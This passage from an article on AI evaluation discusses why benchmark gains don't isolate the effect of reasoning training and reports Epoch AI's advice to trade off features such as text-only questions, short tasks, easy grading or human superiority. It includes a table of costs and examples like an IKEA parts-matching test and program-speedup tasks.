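The rise doesn't show what reasoning training contributed, because the 2025 and 2026 agents differ in their underlying models and probably also in their tools, how long they can work, and how well they handle images and files. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. They are reasoning models too, so having had reasoning training can't explain Fable 5.2's 20-point lead. Astra had also nearly reached the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4, so exam scores are a poor predictor of success on this index.

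To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a developer would have to run one base model with and without that training, in the same agent software with the same tools and budget. Comparing low and high reasoning effort is easier, but it measures the benefit of longer reasoning in a model that has already had the training.

### What to build next

In May 2026, Epoch AI advised benchmark designers to give up at least one feature of the classic reasoning test: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or the requirement that human experts can do better than AI. Each choice has its own cost:

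| Feature to give up | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only questions | Matching furniture parts to the steps in a manual | Low; one person can build such a test in about a week |
| Short tasks | A long series of card games, or writing a competitive C compiler | Long and expensive runs for every model |
| Easy grading | Submitting a paper for a conference award, or an article to a law review | Experts' time and less clear-cut verdicts |
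| Human superiority | Open mathematics problems, or making existing programs faster | Problems that are hard to devise, and no simple percentage to report |

For the furniture test, the team laid out the parts of an IKEA product at a staff outing and labelled them. The best models matched about 40% of the parts to the right step, while people seem to need well under half an hour for the whole task. A low score may reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning, so a test like this checks reasoning training less directly than a text-only test does.

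Longer tasks may not stay difficult. On one test that fills a model's input with data and requires it to keep track of everything, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier scores were below 40%. Human grading stays useful longer but never takes less work, because experts have to read new work from every new system, as the First Proof referees did.

Tasks avoid saturation when scores can keep rising past the best human result. For example, a test that measures how much a model speeds up a program has no fixed maximum score, because a faster version may always be possible. It also has no answer key that could contain errors, and memorising the best known solution doesn't help a model if the aim is to beat it.

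Epoch AI still sees a use for tests of pure reasoning. When an agent fails at a freelance project, the cause could be a reasoning error, a misread image or a badly used tool, and the developer can't tell which from the project's result alone.
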